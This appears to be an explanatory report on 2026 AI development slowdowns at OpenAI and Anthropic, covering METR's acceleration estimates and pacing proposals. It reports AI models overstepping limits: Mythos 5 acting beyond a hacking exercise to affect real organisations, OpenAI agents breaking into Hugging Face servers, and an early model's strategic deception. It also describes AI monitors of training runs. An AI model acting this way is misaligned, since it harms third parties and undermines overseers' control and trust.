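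The UK's AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August and no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.

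Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes to the company's practices and named two alignment problems behind the incidents: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Here an outside finding, from AISI, probably did affect what a company worked on, but it wasn't the only influence. Anthropic was also responding to its own three incidents, and had described both problems in earlier system cards.

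Releases that an outsider changed are harder to find. The best example is from May 2025, when Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised the company not to deploy it, even internally, because of how readily it deceived people strategically. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Its own staff had noticed similar problems, so it might have done this without Apollo's advice. The timing probably also made the advice easier to follow, because a company can act on a warning about an unfinished model without cancelling a launch.

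## What made AI companies slow down in 2026?

Apollo's advice in 2025 affected one unfinished model. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the second half of 2026, when they stopped or delayed parts of their own training. A measurement, an incident or the judgement of a company's leaders could have caused each slowdown. The cause matters because better measurements should make a company more careful if measurements can slow it down, but if only incidents can, the company will always act after something has gone wrong.

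### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had temporarily slowed down. Press reports mostly mention a two-week pause, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes four stoppages of different lengths:

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the Hugging Face incident, with work resuming task by task |
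| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Many tasks involving Astra, then an unreleased model | Until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems |

Smaller training runs and product work continued, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any AI development over safety concerns.

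Accounts of the cause differ. OpenAI's statement attributes the pause both to the July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and to preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Forlini, the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), also in Fortune, presents the pause as a response to the attack.

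The incident probably started the slowdown, and a measurement then extended it for the Astra models. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after the attack, but did not decide until 7 August that Astra might be Critical. The two-week pause was over by 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August, although OpenAI may already have had some of the evidence about Astra by then. The rating better explains the longer restrictions on Astra, because OpenAI gives it as the reason for requiring its strictest security for those models. Even so, GPT-6 Astra was available to the public by October.

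The Critical rating measures what a model can do, so it gave OpenAI a reason to stop but no way to tell when to start again. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before resuming its largest run, but it did not say how much would be enough.

OpenAI's new monitoring system has a clearer rule. AI monitors watch training runs and tests, and page staff if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Doubt is therefore a reason to stop, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI gave good figures more weight than testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

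### Anthropic's pause in the summer

Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan reports that the pause followed two incidents, including Mythos 5's unauthorised behaviour in AISI's hacking exercise. An incident clearly triggered the pause, but not all of the company's security work was reactive. Since April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security.

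Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the two companies' pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### How METR measured the speed of research

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, a pace METR was already trying to measure.

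Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Their main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared how quickly scores rose in two periods:

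$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{points gained per month since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per month, March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

Anthropic progressed an estimated 1.9 times as fast as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR concludes more broadly that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

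Outsiders would struggle to detect the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and that its rate otherwise stayed the same. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument untenable. He was surprised that so many people had not expected the result, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5.

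METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work.

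### Twice as fast, or ten times?

People who disagree about how much AI speeds up research are sometimes measuring different things. A company can ask its staff how much faster they work, count the code they produce, or track how quickly its models improve. These methods can give very different answers even if each measurement is accurate.

Staff often answer survey questions inaccurately. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey, citing its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research long before automating all of it.

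Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find more efficient methods. If compute contributes $c$ to the old growth rate and better methods contribute $m$, then doubling total growth without speeding up compute requires a new contribution from methods, $m'$, such that

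$$c + m' = 2(c + m), \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{m'}{m} = 2 + \frac{c}{m}$$

Methods must now improve 2.5 times as fast if compute used to contribute half as much as methods, or 3 times as fast if the two used to contribute equally.

Researchers also need compute for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, doubling progress then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that the labour speed-up needed today is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

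So Anthropic could truthfully say that AI makes its researchers ten times faster but its progress only twice as fast. Cotra stresses that her estimate is very uncertain. It would change a lot if, for example, experimental compute mattered more than labour.

Counting code has similar problems. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer Anthropic's research speed-up partly from code counts, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. A commenter on his post considers researchers who used to spend half their time on code and half on other work. If every piece of research needs the two in fixed proportions, even instant code could at most double their output. If a company in that position wrote five times as much code, much of that code wouldn't advance its research.

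METR's later paper on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Capabilities researchers have usually had better measures than safety researchers, but these disputes show that their advantage is smaller in measuring how fast their own field is moving.

### The threshold Anthropic expected to meet

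The July version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

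Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. In the first week of November, it wrote in its investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its estimate on 5 November, and on 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

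Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by observation. The evidence is too imprecise to settle this. The estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, but its margin of error extends well above and below. If Anthropic counted only the acceleration caused by AI, METR's 80% would reduce the figure to

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

The policy doesn't clearly require that calculation, because the acceleration only has to be plausibly due to AI. Two careful people could therefore use the same data and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

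The word "expect" makes this dispute less important because it lets Anthropic act before a measurement confirms the danger. This is useful when progress is fast and measurement is slow, but it also gives the company more control over when it declares the threshold met, since outsiders can't check what it expects. METR's publication may have prompted the change in wording, though Anthropic already knew much of the underlying evidence. The company may also have been concerned about its legal duties to investors.

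### The measures of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced three voluntary measures by Anthropic. The company had delayed pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

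The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, and that no incident had caused the delay. He presented this as a judgement and did not cite a failed test or the acceleration threshold. Measurements may still have influenced him, since METR's estimate had appeared less than four weeks earlier. But he had already argued for a slowdown in September, so the estimate probably strengthened his view more than it created it. The summer's incidents may also have had a lasting effect, even if no new one prompted the delay.

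In January, Anthropic will have to make another judgement, this time about whether six weeks of safety work achieved enough. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. METR could measure progress on capabilities to within a factor of two or so, but Anthropic has no comparable measure of what its safety work achieved.

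### Why six weeks might mean three days

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Researchers can keep improving their methods and use those improvements when pretraining starts. They mainly lose the help the new model would have given them.

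A simplified calculation shows how small that loss can be. Suppose research would go $s$ times as fast with the new model as with the old one. After a 42-day delay, the company is $42s - 42$ days of ordinary work behind. It makes up that work at speed $s$, so the lasting delay is

$$\frac{42s - 42}{s} = 42\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right) \text{ days}$$

The delay is about 2.7 days if the new model would make research 7% faster, and 21 days if it would double the speed. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

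The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it would apply to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's latest model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence. Lifland's estimates concern earlier milestones:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
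|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |

(Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days, the range Amodei proposes for legislation. The project puts the delay to white-collar automation at 3.5 to 5 months.)

All these figures come from forecasts of a process nobody has observed, so they are much less certain than they look, but they do help to compare the measures. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short, even if dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Six such waits total 84 days, and they would delay progress by less than that because research would continue with the previous model. Gould and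 Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped in September to gain an extra year or two.

Anthropic said it also wanted to improve security and alignment before training the model, and a count of days doesn't measure progress on either. Six weeks could be very useful if the company fixes a weakness that would have let someone steal the model, or nearly useless if the hard problems take years.

Outsiders can't easily tell how real the delay is. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also making other costly changes, and a third expected a whistleblower to come forward if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. Audited compute logs like those Dean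 and Larsen propose would be better evidence.

### Does competition set the pace?

Amodei attributes the industry's speed to competition. In September he wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse. In November he wrote that stopping AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He therefore wants governments to limit every company's pace.

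This explanation fits the length of the slowdowns. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On that view, a company can slow down for weeks but not years without falling too far behind, however worrying its test results are. Anthropic also went ahead with its share sale on 19 November, which raised $81 billion. In September, Karpf had complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI's risks, but not enough to delay the sale.

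The attack on Hugging Face explains the timing of OpenAI's pause better than competition does. OpenAI already had strong rivals before July, so rivalry can't explain why it paused in August rather than June. Anthropic also announced its November delay without first getting a promise from OpenAI to do the same. If competition alone determined these decisions, neither company would have delayed even a few weeks unless it had to.

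Some competition rewards caution. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety while trying not to fall behind. Amodei says this also happens in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the November delay, so investors did not obviously object to it, although one day's price could have moved for many reasons.

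Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and that it encourages its rivals to do both. He believes Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. If so, rivals that follow its example would do more harm by racing than good by adopting its standards. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy.

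Accounts from former OpenAI employees also suggest pressure to put other goals before safety. Examples include Jan Leike's complaint about compute and Mikita Balesni's explanation, which OpenAI disputes, of why he was dismissed. But people who leave after a conflict are more likely than others to have seen the company at its worst.

In late July, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). They asked for help with coordination rather than calling on their own companies to stop, which suggests that they saw rivalry as a serious obstacle. Nolan reports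 that some people in the industry credited the letter for the summer pauses. However, the incidents had prompted the letter, so it is hard to separate the two influences.

The evidence fits a mix of causes. Incidents largely determined when the companies paused in the summer, and Anthropic's leaders decided to delay training in the autumn. Competition limited how much time either company was willing to lose. They could accept longer delays if rival companies trusted a measurement enough to slow down together.

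*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on common limits using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, along with other measurements. In the simplest version, nobody would train a model with lower perplexity than today's best for at least a few months. Pachocki acknowledges that comparing companies would be difficult and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining.

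Larsen and colleagues think the limit would do some good, but that companies could cheat. They point out that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 5, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a billion to the 1% of text fragments that contain a Z. Since perplexity is the exponential of the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each correct fragment, the new figure is about

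$$e^{\,0.99 \ln 5 \,+\, 0.01 \ln 10^9} \approx 6.1$$

A model that never uses one letter looks clearly worse at predicting text but is almost as useful. An inspector would notice the missing letter but might miss a subtler trick. Researchers have had little reason to cheat at perplexity while a low score was only a sign of good work. A limit on how low the score could go would give them a reason to make their models look worse.

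Pachocki would keep the limits in place until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". Companies would also need to agree on how to measure progress in safety research, or they would not know when to lift the limits.
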